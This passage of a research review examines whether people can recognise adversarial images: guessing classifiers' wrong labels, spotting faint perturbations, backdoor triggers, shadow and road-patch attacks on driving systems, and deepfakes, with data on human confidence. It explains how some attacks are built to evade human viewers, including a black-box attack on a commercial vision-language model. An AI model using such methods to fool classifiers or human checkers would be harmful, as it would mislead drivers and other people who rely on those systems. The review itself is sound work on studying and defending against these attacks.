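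If only one network mislabels an image, the error might be a quirk of that network, so the fifth experiment used 20 images that at least nine out of ten networks labelled the same way. People again agreed with the networks more often than chance when the alternative labels were random, and slightly less often than chance when the alternatives suited the image. They also agreed with one another more than with the networks.

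Firestone objected that the first experiment came close to "double-dipping". The experimenters see images much as other people do, so if they choose labels that look right to them, other people will probably choose those labels too. Dujmović and colleagues agreed that this was a risk. In the fifth experiment they based the competing labels on suggestions from 20 other people, but the first author had already removed any images that looked like real examples of the class. Removing those images lowers agreement between people and the network, while using random wrong labels raises it. Nobody has tested people with all 1,000 labels, so we don't know how often they would agree with the network if they had the same choices.

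Firestone accepted that people performed at chance on the new static images. He attributes this to acuity, because the network receives exact pixel values while people have to see the image through their eyes. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the same algorithm produces some images that people can decipher and others that they can't, and that some attacks work by changing an object's colour or pose, which anyone can see. These are good reasons to doubt acuity as a general explanation, but neither rules it out for fine-grained static. Enlarging the static until every pixel was easy to see would be a more direct test.

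### What each side's data support

Firestone says the original paper's conclusion was modest, that human intuition is a better guide to machine errors than people had assumed. The data, including the critics' own calculations, support this. Most of the patterned images contain something visible that makes the machine's label fit better than a random one.

But Dujmović and colleagues point out that the paper also describes "surprisingly universal agreement" and suggests that people detect "deeper features" of the images. The evidence for deeper features is mainly the 62% agreement in Experiment 2. The network usually gave its first choice over 99% confidence, so its second choice may have been a weak competitor, and agreement fell much further when the labels were chosen to suit the image. The data show that people can often narrow down the possible labels but can seldom identify the one the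 network chose.

Dujmović and colleagues conclude that people and current networks recognise objects in fundamentally different ways. Their fifth experiment is the best evidence for this, because it shows that networks can agree with one another about an image while people see something else in it. But an algorithm had designed all 20 images to fool a network, so they give little idea of how similarly people and networks recognise objects in ordinary photographs.

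### Explaining an error and spotting one

The guessing task tests whether people can explain an error they already know about, not whether they can detect one. Zhou and Firestone told participants that the machine's answers were surprising, and in the digit experiment the correct digit was not among the options. Every picture in the main experiments was adversarial, so there could be no false alarms, and sensitivity (d′) cannot be calculated from the results.

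The guessing task shows that people can see some alterations that they disregard when naming the object. Zhou and Firestone say that the researchers who created the perturbed digits concluded that people could not perceive the alterations, because they still gave the original answer. That does not follow, since someone can see stray marks on a 4 and still call it a 4. The task gave people a reason to consider what else the marks might suggest.

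Zhou and Firestone think the ability to guess a machine's wrong answer could be useful in practice. A person who notices odd marks on a speed limit sign and suspects tampering has only a few possible false readings to consider, though they have to become suspicious first.

People seem to find it much harder to predict errors when they don't know which pictures the machine got wrong. In *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, Folke, Li and colleagues (2021) mixed pictures that a classifier had labelled correctly with ones it had mislabelled, and asked 160 people to choose its answer from two options. The hardest were "natural adversarial images", unaltered photographs that the classifier confidently gets wrong. When people received no further help, the fitted log-odds of predicting the classifier's answer to these were −1.06, or a probability of about 26%, where guessing would give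 50%. For correctly labelled pictures, the fitted probability was about 97%.

These participants mostly assumed that the classifier was right. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) also found that people expect a classifier's answers to match their own unless they receive an explanation. When Folke and colleagues added saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that influenced the classifier, performance on the natural adversarial images rose to about 49%, roughly the level of guessing.

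The comparison with Zhou and Firestone is inexact because natural adversarial images contain no tampering to notice, and Folke and colleagues expected them to be harder for people than visibly distorted ones. But the results suggest that much of people's success in the guessing task depended on being told that the machine had made a mistake.

### When the question is "What is this?"

Participants in Experiment 3b chose their own label for a fooling image instead of guessing anyone else's. They were asked, "If you had to pick a label for it ..." Their agreement with the network was 10%, the same as when other participants tried to think like a machine.

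Zhou and Firestone take this to mean that the agreement does not depend on the unusual instructions. The blog post suggests a simpler reading, that people in both versions of the task pick the label the picture most resembles. If so, "theory of mind" is a misleading name, since participants may not have been reasoning about the machine.

Experiment 3b also does not show that the images fooled people. The question was worded to allow for the possibility that none of the labels fit, but participants had no way to say so. Zhou and Firestone did not ask "What is this?" about the altered photographs and digits, which do have a correct label. Most people would presumably have named the original object if asked.

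In an earlier conference paper, *Humans cannot decipher adversarial images*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2019) asked a similar question with ten labels and had participants rate their confidence from 0 to 100%. The ratings were far below the network's average confidence of 99.6%, and were lowest for the digit images, where participants also agreed with the network least. Low confidence is the right response to a fooling image, even when a participant agrees with the network.

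### Looking like something and looking to be it

Zhou and Firestone doubt that participants truly recognised most of the images. They distinguish between looking *like* something and looking *to be* that thing. A cloud can look like a dog, and a snakeskin shoe can look like a snake in some respects, without anyone mistaking either for the animal. Similarly, the golden blob looks more like a bagel than a baseball, but it does not look to be a bagel.

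A standard classifier cannot express this difference, because it must label every image unless its designers allow it to withhold a label. A forced-choice experiment also requires people to pick a label, so their answers can match the network's even for images they would never mistake for the object. Wichmann and Geirhos make the related point that anticipating a network's answer is "very different from being susceptible" to the attack.

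Experimenters could separate the two judgements by asking, after each choice, whether the image is actually a picture of the thing chosen. People would probably say no for most of the fooling images, which would show that they can reject an image even while seeing why a network labelled it as it did. None of the experiments included this question.

### The "knowable noise" conjecture

Zhou and Firestone do not expect people to decipher every attack. They doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered panda, even if "gibbon" were one of two options. Their "knowable noise" conjecture says that people will tend to see a resemblance to the attacker's target class when three conditions hold:

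1. The alteration is visible to a physical sensor such as the eye.
2. The attack is robust and transferable, so it survives changes such as rotation and also fools other networks.
3. The attacked system recognises a wide range of objects as accurately as people do.

The panda fails the first condition, and Zhou and Firestone add that a small rotation or rescaling usually undoes attacks of that kind. The new static images that nobody could decipher are not a clear counterexample either, because Dujmović and colleagues built each one to fool a single network and did not select them for transfer to other networks. Their fifth experiment is closer to a test, since its images were visible and fooled nearly all of ten networks. Those images resembled their target class more than a random class, but no more than other classes chosen to suit them. The conjecture does not specify which comparison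 counts, so it is unclear whether the experiment supports it.

The third condition is also a problem for the original evidence, because AlexNet is well below human accuracy on ImageNet. Even the patterned images from the first experiments therefore arguably fall outside the conjecture. The strongest support for the conjecture comes from Gaziv and colleagues' work on robust networks, in which people usually chose the target category.

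A visible pattern may also resemble something other than the target. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) magnified the alterations and showed them to people without the photographs. People could name the object in the original photograph with high accuracy, even though the attack was meant to mask it.

Robust networks still draw the lines between categories differently from people. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each designed to make two robust networks confidently give it different labels. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each of the four networks involved predicted their choices about 50% of the time, while the majority view of other participants predicted them about 86% of the time.

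The average across the four networks had to be 50%, because whenever two networks disagreed and a person chose between their answers, one network matched the choice and the other did not. The informative result is that none of the four did much better than the others. Seventeen other robust networks, which Reznik and colleagues did not use to make the pictures, give a fairer comparison. They matched people's choices 67% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time. The pictures do not test the conjecture directly, because a label that one robust network gives and another does not has failed to transfer.

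## Studies that ask people to pick out the altered images

Researchers who design adversarial attacks routinely describe their changes to images as imperceptible. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such attacks in general this way, and presents one that succeeds 61% of the time against GPT-6.1 Sol, a commercial model that accepts images and text. But when Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) looked into the claim in *Hide and Seek*, very few designers had tested whether viewers could see the changes.

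Unlike the labelling and guessing tasks, asking people to pick out altered images from a mix of altered and unaltered ones directly measures whether they can detect manipulation.

### How large a change people notice

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, studied how detection depends on the perturbation budget. They recruited 330 paid participants through Prolific, an online study service, and asked each to judge 50 photographs of birds as altered or not. The set consisted of ten originals, each shown once unaltered and once at L∞ budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 out of 255. Participants first saw examples of the strongest and weakest alterations, so they knew what kind of noise to look for.

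People almost always missed the smallest changes, at 1/255. They noticed most changes at 4/255 and above, and over 80% at 8/255. The low rate at 1/255 helps rule out the possibility that people scored well at 8/255 by calling nearly every image altered, because they would then have flagged the faintest changes too.

The design may have made the task easier than it would be in practice, because everyone saw five versions of each bird. A participant who remembered a clean version could compare the others with it, and a very grainy version would show what to look for in the rest. Someone checking a single photograph from an unknown source has neither advantage.

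Redgrave and Czajka argue that small changes are more dangerous than large ones when a human operator is watching, because the operator could catch the large ones. Their accuracy figures for bird photographs support this. An ordinary network labelled 73.7% of unaltered photographs correctly, but only 0.15% after changes of at most 1/255, so an attacker targeting such a network does not need a change large enough for people to notice.

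Adversarial training makes a network harder to fool. The most robust network that Redgrave and Czajka tested at 8/255 scored 61% on unaltered photographs and still scored 51% at 1/255. Its score fell to 8% only when the attacker used the full 8/255, which people usually noticed. In principle, a robust network and a human viewer could partly make up for each other's weaknesses, although a network that is right only half the time offers weak initial protection. Changes computed against a robust network may also look different from the ones people saw in the survey.

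Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, tested an even smaller change. They computed alterations that would change how strongly neurons responded in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing that supports object recognition. The smallest alterations had an L2 size of 1, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a larger change, with an L2 size of 1.73. Spread evenly over an image of 224 by 224 pixels, an alteration of size 1 moves each colour value by about two thirds of one step on a scale of 0 to 255.

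Guo and colleagues tested whether people could see these alterations by showing 50 online participants two images in quick succession, for 100 milliseconds each, and asking whether they were identical. Half of the pairs were identical. Participants answered correctly 51% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. They were paying attention, since they got 97.4% right on occasional trials that paired two different photographs.

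People who scored 51% may still have had a weak ability to see the changes, because such an ability barely raises scores on this kind of task. Suppose someone can classify a single image as altered or unaltered with 57% accuracy, and answers "different" whenever their two verdicts differ. They will be correct when both verdicts are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.57 × 0.57 + 0.43 × 0.43 of the time, or about 51%. Longer viewing might also have helped. Still, any ability to detect these changes was very slight.

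The monkey's neurons did respond to changes of this size. This fits Elsayed and Mozer's suggestion that an alteration can influence the visual system without the viewer being able to report it. But the evidence is indirect, because the neurons were a monkey's and the reports came from people.

### Checking with and without the original

Liu and colleagues studied how much knowing what images should look like would help a person check a collection for signs of attack. They reproduced 20 published attacks on six datasets and sent questionnaires to computer science students at three institutions. The 1,526 responses contained about 30,000 judgements. In one version of the questionnaire, students saw each suspect image beside its original and said whether the two looked identical. In another, they saw three unaltered images from the same dataset, then judged 20 images as benign or suspicious.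 The third version was the same as the second but without the reference images.

Ten of the attacks were adversarial attacks in the usual sense, and the other ten were backdoor attacks. In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with a network before anyone uses it so that a particular trigger, such as a small square or a colour filter, later produces a wrong label. The pooled results therefore describe attacks on image classifiers in general.

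| What the viewer could compare with | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original image | 75.9% | 5.2% | 2.33 | 0.46 |
| Three unaltered images from the same dataset | 62.2% | 12.5% | 1.46 | 0.42 |
| Nothing | 67.9% | 23.7% | 1.18 | 0.13 |

The last two columns give the sensitivity and criterion calculated from the pooled rates. With reference images, for example, z(0.622) is 0.31 and z(0.125) is −1.15, so d′ is 1.46. The values in the top row are only a rough guide, because comparing two images is a different task from judging one.

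Students without reference images caught more of the altered images than students with references. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence against the common claim that adversarial images easily go unnoticed by novices who don't know the dataset. They also point out that false alarms nearly doubled, and say people become "more aggressive" in flagging images when they have nothing to compare them with.

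The calculation supports that second observation and undermines the first. Students without references had lower sensitivity and a lower criterion (0.13, compared with 0.42 with references), which means that they were readier to say "suspicious". The lower criterion led them to catch more attacks but also to reject more good images. With the stricter criterion, their sensitivity of 1.18 would have given them about 57% hits, fewer than the group with references.

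The fall in sensitivity is less certain, because pooling can distort d′. In an invented example, people have a d′ of 2 on each of two datasets, but they are cautious on one, with 50% hits and 2% false alarms, and suspicious on the other, with 98% hits and 50% false alarms. Averaging the rates gives 74% hits and 26% false alarms, which correspond to a d′ of only about 1.3.

Liu and colleagues' datasets differed in this way. Students raised false alarms on fewer than 5.5% of ImageNet photographs in every version of the study. On MNIST-M, which combines handwritten digits with patches of colour photographs, the rate was 30.3% with reference images and 48.8% without. The rates also combine students who may have set very different thresholds. Some of the drop from 1.46 to 1.18 could therefore be an artefact, but the higher hit rate is still not evidence that people could distinguish the images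 better.

The students also worked quickly. When they had reference images, their median time for all 20 judgements was 66 seconds, or about three seconds each. A professional auditor might look longer, though probably not with thousands of images to check.

Liu and colleagues tried to repeat the study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They stopped after 200 questionnaires because workers reported a difference between two identical images about as often as between two unrelated ones. Guo and colleagues got careful answers from participants recruited on the same marketplace, so the marketplace is not necessarily the problem. But a poorly controlled online survey can make any attack look hard to detect, because many respondents answer at random.

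### The kind of change matters

The averages for different kinds of attack were far apart:

| Kind of change | Detected beside the original | Detected with reference images |
|---|---|---|
| Faint noise from adversarial attacks | 62.0% | 49.4% |
| Changes to the whole image, such as filters or warping | 72.9% | about 50% |
| Patches | 92.7% | 89.0% |

Some backdoor attacks also used faint noise, which people noticed 70 to 80% of the time. These attackers have to train a network to recognise the noise, so they need a stronger pattern than attackers who exploit an existing weakness.

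When students saw the altered image beside the original, the adversarial attack they noticed least often was Carlini and Wagner's, which they detected 23.3% of the time. This attack searches for the smallest change that will fool the network. Liu and colleagues used a budget of 8/255 for most of the other noise attacks, and they conclude that this is too strong to go unnoticed.

The 49.4% detection rate for noise is lower than the rate of over 80% that Redgrave and Czajka found at 8/255. However, the lower figure averages over attacks that minimise their changes as well as ones that use the full budget. Redgrave and Czajka's participants had also seen an example of the noise and several versions of each bird. The rate at which people detect "an 8/255 attack" evidently depends a good deal on the pictures and the preparation.

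One backdoor attack used an Instagram filter as its trigger. Students spotted the filtered images 98.6% of the time when they could see the originals, but only 33 to 39% of the time when they couldn't. Although the filter changes the colours drastically, the result looks like many other photographs, so viewers have no reason to suspect it.

WaNet, a backdoor attack that slightly warps the image, was the hardest to detect when students had only reference images. They flagged 17.8% of the warped images, compared with 12.5% of unaltered images overall, which gives a d′ of about 0.2. This independent result is consistent with an earlier test on human viewers by WaNet's designers, who reported that the attack was very hard to notice.

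How easily people notice an alteration also depends on the picture. People noticed noise less in the detailed photographs of ImageNet than in images with a plain background, such as computer-generated digits. Small patches of a fixed size were less noticeable in larger images.

*IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025) uses similar observations to design an attack. The method places a patch where the image strongly influences the classifier and has enough texture to hide it. It then adjusts the patch in a way meant to preserve each pixel's basic colour, because people are less sensitive to changes in brightness and saturation. Dutta and Zhang describe the results as "highly imperceptible to humans". Liu and colleagues' findings make it plausible that such patches are less visible than earlier ones, but the students caught about nine in ten of the earlier patches, which left a lot of room for improvement.

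### Recoloured and regenerated photographs

In SCOOTER, Fazlija and colleagues studied six unrestricted attacks and had a separate group of 50 to 74 people judge each one. Each participant rated 50 unaltered ImageNet photographs and 50 altered ones on a five-point scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Both sets were chosen at random, so participants did not usually see an altered photograph together with its original.

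| Attack | Method | Mean rating, altered | Mean rating, unaltered | Photographs on which it fooled the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | Shifts hue and saturation | −1.06 | 0.92 | 14% |
| cAdv | Recolours parts of the image | −1.67 | 0.92 | 31% |
| NCF | Recolours objects from a library of realistic colours | −1.69 | 1.03 | 92% |
| DiffAttack | Redraws the image with a generator, holding its structure steady | −1.39 | 1.00 | 45% |
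| AdvPP | Redraws the image while trying to preserve its meaning | −0.52 | 0.59 | 8% |
| ACA | Redraws the image more freely | −1.16 | 0.72 | 43% |

To count as imperceptible, an attack had to pass an equivalence test. This test assumes that the two average ratings differ by more than a set margin, then checks whether the data are strong enough to reject that assumption. An ordinary statistical test would not be enough, because it can fail to find a difference simply because the sample is too small. Fazlija and colleagues chose a margin of 0.2 points, based on how much the average rating for unaltered photographs varied across repeated random samples of 50 people from their first three experiments.

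None of the six attacks passed the equivalence test. Failing the test does not by itself prove that people can see a difference, but the differences here were large enough to show that they can. The smallest, for AdvPP, was 1.1 points, more than five times the equivalence margin, and the largest was 2.7.

AdvPP's images came closest to passing as unaltered, with an average rating between "unsure" and "probably modified". The participants who saw AdvPP or ACA images also gave the unaltered photographs unusually low ratings, and both groups took about 23 minutes rather than the usual 18 or 19. Fazlija and colleagues think that subtler alterations made people examine every image more closely and trust the real ones less. This explanation is uncertain because each group consisted of different people. If they are right, an attack that people detect fairly often can still do some harm by making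 them doubt genuine pictures.

Fazlija and colleagues also conclude that attacks that fool the model more often are not generally harder for people to see. Their figures suggest that these attacks were actually easier to see. NCF fooled the model most often and received the lowest ratings, while AdvPP fooled it least often and received the highest.

A seventh attack, GA-DMI-FSA, fits the same pattern. It is designed to fool networks the attacker cannot inspect. It fooled the model on under 4% of photographs, and 50 further participants gave its images an average of −0.52. Across all seven attacks, the rank correlation between success and visibility is about 0.89, although seven is a small number for a general rule.

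The choice of model may explain part of this. Fazlija and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained network, reasoning that a realistic target would have some protection. They acknowledge that such a network may force attackers to make more obvious changes. An attacker facing an ordinary network might succeed with a milder recolouring that people would accept.

To check whether their findings depended on the robust network, Fazlija and colleagues ran the altered images through four ordinary networks. Images that fooled more of these networks were not consistently easier or harder for people to detect. But the findings could still depend on the robust network, because all of the images were made to fool it. A direct test would require new images made to fool an ordinary network, which they decided against because of the cost.

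Screening participants could also have raised detection. To enter the main study, people had to pick out the modified image in at least five of six pairs, which excluded those worst at such judgements. The effect seems to have been small. In the cAdv experiment, Fazlija and colleagues also collected ratings from seven people who had got only four pairs right, and including them moved the average for altered images from −1.67 to −1.65.

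### Designers' claims and automated scores

Bhattad and colleagues, who designed cAdv, reported that viewers liked its images almost as much as the originals, but cAdv received nearly the lowest ratings in SCOOTER.

The two studies asked different questions, and their images may also have differed. Fazlija and colleagues note that the example images in the original papers look less heavily altered than their own, perhaps because the attacks' designers picked good examples or attacked less robust networks. A low detection rate in the paper that introduced an attack may therefore be accurate for that paper's images and question but a poor guide to how the attack performs elsewhere.

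Many designers calculate a score for image quality or similarity instead of testing human viewers. Liu and colleagues compared 24 such measures with their students' judgements. When students could see the original image, 11 measures correlated strongly with detection, with a rank correlation above 0.7 in absolute value. This is expected, since most of the measures also compare an image with its original. No measure correlated strongly when students could not see the original. The measures worked well for noise spread over the whole image, where the best reached 0.84 when students could see the original, but not for patches or filters.

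When Fazlija and colleagues combined eight automated scores, NCF ranked best of the six attacks, although people found it the easiest to detect. In a separate comparison of individual images, TOPIQ did best of 15 measures, but its correlation with human ratings was rarely above 0.3. GPT-4o also judged most AdvPP images to be real.

A similarity score indicates reasonably well whether people will notice faint noise, but there is currently no good substitute for asking them about other kinds of alteration.

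### What participants knew and what they were judging

Participants in all these studies knew they were looking for altered images. SCOOTER's advertisement read, "How good are you at detecting modified images?", and the site had a leaderboard for the best scores. Some of Liu and colleagues' students had already learned about adversarial attacks in the subject they had chosen. People who come across an altered image while doing other work do not have this preparation.

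Altered images were also far more common in these studies than they would be in most real collections. They made up half of the photographs in SCOOTER's main task and half of the images that Guo and colleagues showed. The share was 80% in Redgrave and Czajka's survey and about 90% in Liu and colleagues' side-by-side comparison. A participant who notices how common they are has good reason to say "altered" when in doubt, which raises both hits and false alarms.

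The studies asked about appearance more than intent. SCOOTER instructed participants to count any edit as a modification, including a social media filter or a conversion to black and white. A participant who rates a lizard with bright red patches as "definitely modified" has detected a manipulation, but may think somebody was playing with a photo editor. Redgrave and Czajka asked only whether an image was perturbed, and Guo and colleagues asked only whether two images were identical.

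Liu and colleagues came closest to asking about deception, since their students could call an image "suspicious". But the researchers took this to mean "unnatural or malicious", so the answer doesn't separate odd-looking pictures from attacks. The results suggest that the students were responding largely to oddness. Without reference images, they flagged nearly half of the untouched MNIST-M pictures, which are harmless but look strange. They accepted most of the normal-looking images with the Instagram filter, even though these carried a trigger meant to control a network.

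None of the studies asked people to tell an adversarial alteration from a harmless one. An experimenter could test this by adding photographs with ordinary filters, compression damage or random noise of the same strength, and asking people which images someone had altered to mislead. With faint noise, people would probably find this very difficult, because adversarial and random patterns can both look like grain.

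## Noticing without a warning, and how well people judge their own accuracy

People scrolling through photographs or driving past a road sign usually have no warning that someone may have tampered with what they see. Very few experiments on adversarial attacks have tested people in that position. No study seems to have asked people how sure they were that each adversarial image was altered, and then checked whether they were surer when they were right. The most direct evidence on unprompted noticing comes from drivers watching roads. The evidence on confidence is indirect and comes mainly from edited photographs, deepfakes and AI-generated images.

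### Drivers who did not know about the attack

*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) describes an attack on cars that keep themselves in lane. The attacker puts up a canopy with two long slits beside a road. Sunlight through the slits casts bright stripes onto the shaded tarmac, and the car mistakes them for lane markings. The researchers showed simulated driving videos to 60 licensed drivers, telling them the study was about different weather conditions. Participants pressed the space bar whenever something seemed abnormal, and the researchers excluded anyone who worked out the study's real purpose.

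In clear weather, the drivers reported something abnormal in 20% of trials with the stripes and 14% of trials without them, which gives a d′ of only about 0.24. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because a key press counted as a hit only while the stripes were visible, but as a false alarm at any point in an ordinary video. On wet roads, the drivers missed the stripes in 85% of trials, compared with 80% in clear weather.

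The conditions were otherwise favourable to noticing. The car moved at about 10 km/h, the road had no traffic, and the request to report anything abnormal was a mild prompt. But the stripes were patches of sunlight, and some drivers may have seen them clearly and recognised them as that.

*Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that uses a road patch with a dirt-like pattern to make a car leave its lane. The researchers told 100 drivers that a survey was about road surfaces, showed them the driver's view at several moments before the car would leave the lane, and asked whether they would take over the steering. Fewer than 25% said they would take over just before the patch took effect, even with the most conspicuous of three patterns. At a distance that still left time to react, the rate for the two subtler patterns was about the same as for a clean patch.

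These figures measure whether participants perceived danger more than whether they noticed the patch. The most conspicuous patch had dense, prominent marks, so many participants probably saw them and thought them harmless. Sato and colleagues also excluded anyone who wanted to take over on the unaltered road, which removed the most cautious drivers. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023) reports a similar test of subtle patches, in which fewer than 20% of participants would have taken over after seeing still images, and none after seeing videos.

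The evidence on road signs is harder to interpret. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) presents computer-generated designs that a car recognises as a stop sign but most people do not. To avoid suggesting an attack, the researchers asked 121 people whether each image was "likely to appear in daily life". Only 41% said yes for the new designs, so most participants found them out of place, but the researchers did not report a comparable figure for ordinary stop signs. Someone can also find a sign decorated with a panda unlikely without suspecting that it is meant to mislead a car.

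There is even less research on people's confidence when judging adversarial images. Elsayed and colleagues inferred confidence from response times, and Dujmović and colleagues collected confidence ratings for the labels people gave to fooling images. Fazlija and colleagues did use a five-point scale to measure how sure people were that a photograph had been modified, but average ratings cannot show whether people who answered "definitely" were right more often than those who answered "probably".

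### A deepfake among ordinary videos

A deepfake is a video, image or recording in which AI has imitated or altered a person's likeness. Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, tested whether people notice one unprompted. They recruited 1,093 people in the UK and showed one group five genuine clips of the actor Tom Cruise, and a second group four of those clips and a high-quality deepfake of him. They then asked all participants whether they had noticed anything out of the ordinary.

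In the group that saw the deepfake, 32.9% reported something odd, compared with 34.1% in the group that saw only genuine clips. The first figure therefore can't be read as the share of viewers who noticed the deepfake. People who already knew about deepfakes were about 12 percentage points more likely to report something odd, but this gap was not significantly larger when a deepfake was present. Their knowledge seems to have made them more willing to report oddities without making them measurably better at spotting the fake.

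A third group saw the same videos as the second, after a warning that at least one was a deepfake. Only 21.6% met the strict standard of selecting the deepfake and nothing else, while 45% selected more than one video. Among people who selected a single video, 39.3% chose the deepfake, compared with the 20% expected from guessing, so warned viewers had some ability to find it. The experiment cannot show how much the warning helped, because the unwarned groups answered a different question.

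### Spotting edited and generated images

Nightingale, Wade and Watson (2017), in *Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?*, showed 707 people ten photographs each, half of them edited. The edits included whitened teeth, missing objects, distorted buildings and shadows that fell the wrong way. People judged 60% of the edited photographs and 28% of the originals to be altered.

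In a second experiment, 659 people viewed new photographs and had to mark where an edit was most likely, even if they believed there was none. They chose a correct region 56% of the time, compared with 17% expected from random choices. Yet they were no better than in the first experiment at saying which photographs were edited. People may therefore perceive more than a yes/no question measures. However, Nightingale and colleagues point out that people may never choose featureless regions such as empty sky, which would make their choices look better than they were.

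Köbis, Doležalová and Soraperra (2021), in *Fooled twice*, showed 210 people 16 short videos and told them that half were deepfakes. Participants still judged 67.4% of the videos to be authentic, and their overall accuracy was 57.6%. Together, these figures imply that they caught about 40% of the deepfakes and wrongly flagged about 25% of the genuine videos. This result is fairly typical. Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024), in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, reviewed 56 papers and found that overall performance was about as good as chance.

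People did much better in some newer studies. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 1,667 adults classified 85% of portraits correctly. Participants had four practice trials with feedback, and every image was a single portrait from a narrow, carefully prepared set. Accuracy fell from 88.5% among people in their twenties to 65.9% among those in their sixties. By contrast, accuracy was 60.3% in *TYCOV*, a year-long online test with 1,217 participants.

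| Study | Material | Fakes called fake | Genuine items called fake | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightingale and colleagues, Experiment 1 | Edited photographs | 60% | 28% | 0.80 |
| Nightingale and colleagues, Experiment 2 | Edited photographs | 65% | 42% | 0.56 |
| Köbis and colleagues | Deepfake videos | about 40% | about 25% | 0.48 |
| Kim and colleagues | AI-generated portraits | 85% | 14% | about 2.1 |
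| *TYCOV* | AI-generated images | 53% | 32% | about 0.5 |

The last two values of d′ come from the pooled rates, so they are approximate.

Kim and colleagues also gave the portraits to 19 AI models that accept images and text. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8%, clearly higher than people in their twenties. Claude Fable 5 caught every generated portrait but also mistook 22.7% of the genuine photographs for generated ones. People mistook generated portraits for genuine ones about as often as they made the opposite mistake.

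### Overconfidence and useful doubt

People are overconfident when they think they are right more often than they are. This is different from low metacognitive sensitivity, which means that people's confidence is a poor guide to which of their answers are right. Suppose someone gets 60% of answers right, and reports 90% confidence in the right answers and 70% in the wrong ones. That person is overconfident, but their lower confidence in the wrong answers still helps show which ones to check.

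Köbis and colleagues found that participants were overconfident. After each video, participants rated their chance of being right on a scale from 50% to 100%. The ratings averaged about 78%, some 20 points above actual accuracy. Accuracy ranged from 47% on the hardest video to 78% on the easiest, while average confidence stayed between 74% and 83%. Confidence therefore gave little indication of which videos were misleading people, though averages for each video cannot show whether individuals were more confident when they were right.

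The rating scale may have exaggerated people's overconfidence. The lowest possible rating was 50%, so someone who was guessing and occasionally chose a higher rating would look overconfident. But participants also overestimated their total score when they could earn money for an accurate estimate. People with the lowest scores overestimated most, partly because a very low score leaves more room to guess too high.

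Confidence predicted accuracy no better in the experiment by Lewis and colleagues. Among warned viewers, about 23% of those with high confidence in their detection ability picked out only the deepfake, compared with 21% of those with medium confidence and 22% with low confidence.

Studies of still images give more favourable results. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, asked 136 people to judge photographs of the kind used as evidence in civil disputes, such as pictures of damaged goods. Overall accuracy was 64.8%, but it rose from about 30% for answers with a confidence rating of 2 to 82% for those rated 7. Confident answers were therefore much more likely to be correct than hesitant ones, even though accuracy on images from the two best generators was no better than chance.

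A conference abstract, *Discriminability varies across themes of visual scenes in a 2AFC task*, likewise reports that people comparing real and AI-generated scenes were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. But confidence was a poor guide to which kinds of scene were easy. People judged pictures of food most accurately, yet were more confident about pictures of people.

Kim and colleagues surveyed people after the test and found a moderate correlation of 0.38 between their confidence and their accuracy. This suggests that more confident people tended to be more accurate. It doesn't show that anyone knew which of their own answers were wrong, because it compares people with each other.

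Participants could barely tell deepfake videos from genuine ones, so they had little evidence on which to base a confidence rating. The weaker results for deepfakes therefore need not mean that people are worse at judging their own accuracy on videos. The measure meta-d′ is meant to allow for this difficulty.

Experience with easy fakes may also make people overconfident. In the UNSW news release *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026), the psychologist Amy Dawel says that people who have used popular image tools may not realise how realistic the best face generators have become. Even "super-recognisers", who are exceptionally good at recognising faces, had only a modest advantage in spotting AI faces.

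People may also misjudge their own biases. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) asked two groups which answer they favoured when they could not decide. In the group that judged unusual scenes, 89% said "AI-generated". Yet this group had recognised only about 40% of the generated images and had accepted 79% of the real ones, so overall they erred strongly towards believing that images were real. Their answers when undecided may have differed from this overall pattern.

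### Warnings, practice and training

General appeals to be careful seem to improve accuracy very little. Köbis and colleagues had some participants read about the dangers of deepfakes and offered others £3 if a randomly chosen answer was correct. These groups averaged 9.3 and 9.2 correct answers out of 16, compared with 9.1 for everyone else. However, this comparison is of little use for judging how unwarned viewers would do, because all three groups knew that half the videos were fake, and most participants already described themselves as highly motivated.

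Showing people examples looks more promising. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, a few examples raised accuracy from 42% to 56% on generated images and from 78% to 82% on real ones. People got better at telling the two apart, since a greater readiness to say "fake" would only have lowered their accuracy on real images. Their sensitivity (d′), calculated from the pooled rates, rose from about 0.6 to 1.1.

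*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* reports that brief, structured training raised analysts' accuracy by 9 points from 72%. Accuracy on real images rose by 14.2 points. If half the images were real, accuracy on generated images rose by only about 4 points, so the training mainly reduced false alarms. That can matter a great deal to an organisation whose staff must investigate every image they flag.

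Practice does not always help. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), participants scored only slightly above chance on portraits and improved little over repeated sessions. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* (Somoray, Miller and Holmes, 2025) reviewed attempts to improve detection and found mixed results. Training can help only if the images contain signs that people can learn to see, and those signs may disappear as generators improve. The same limit presumably applies to adversarial images, since examples could teach people to recognise visible noise but not changes too small to see.

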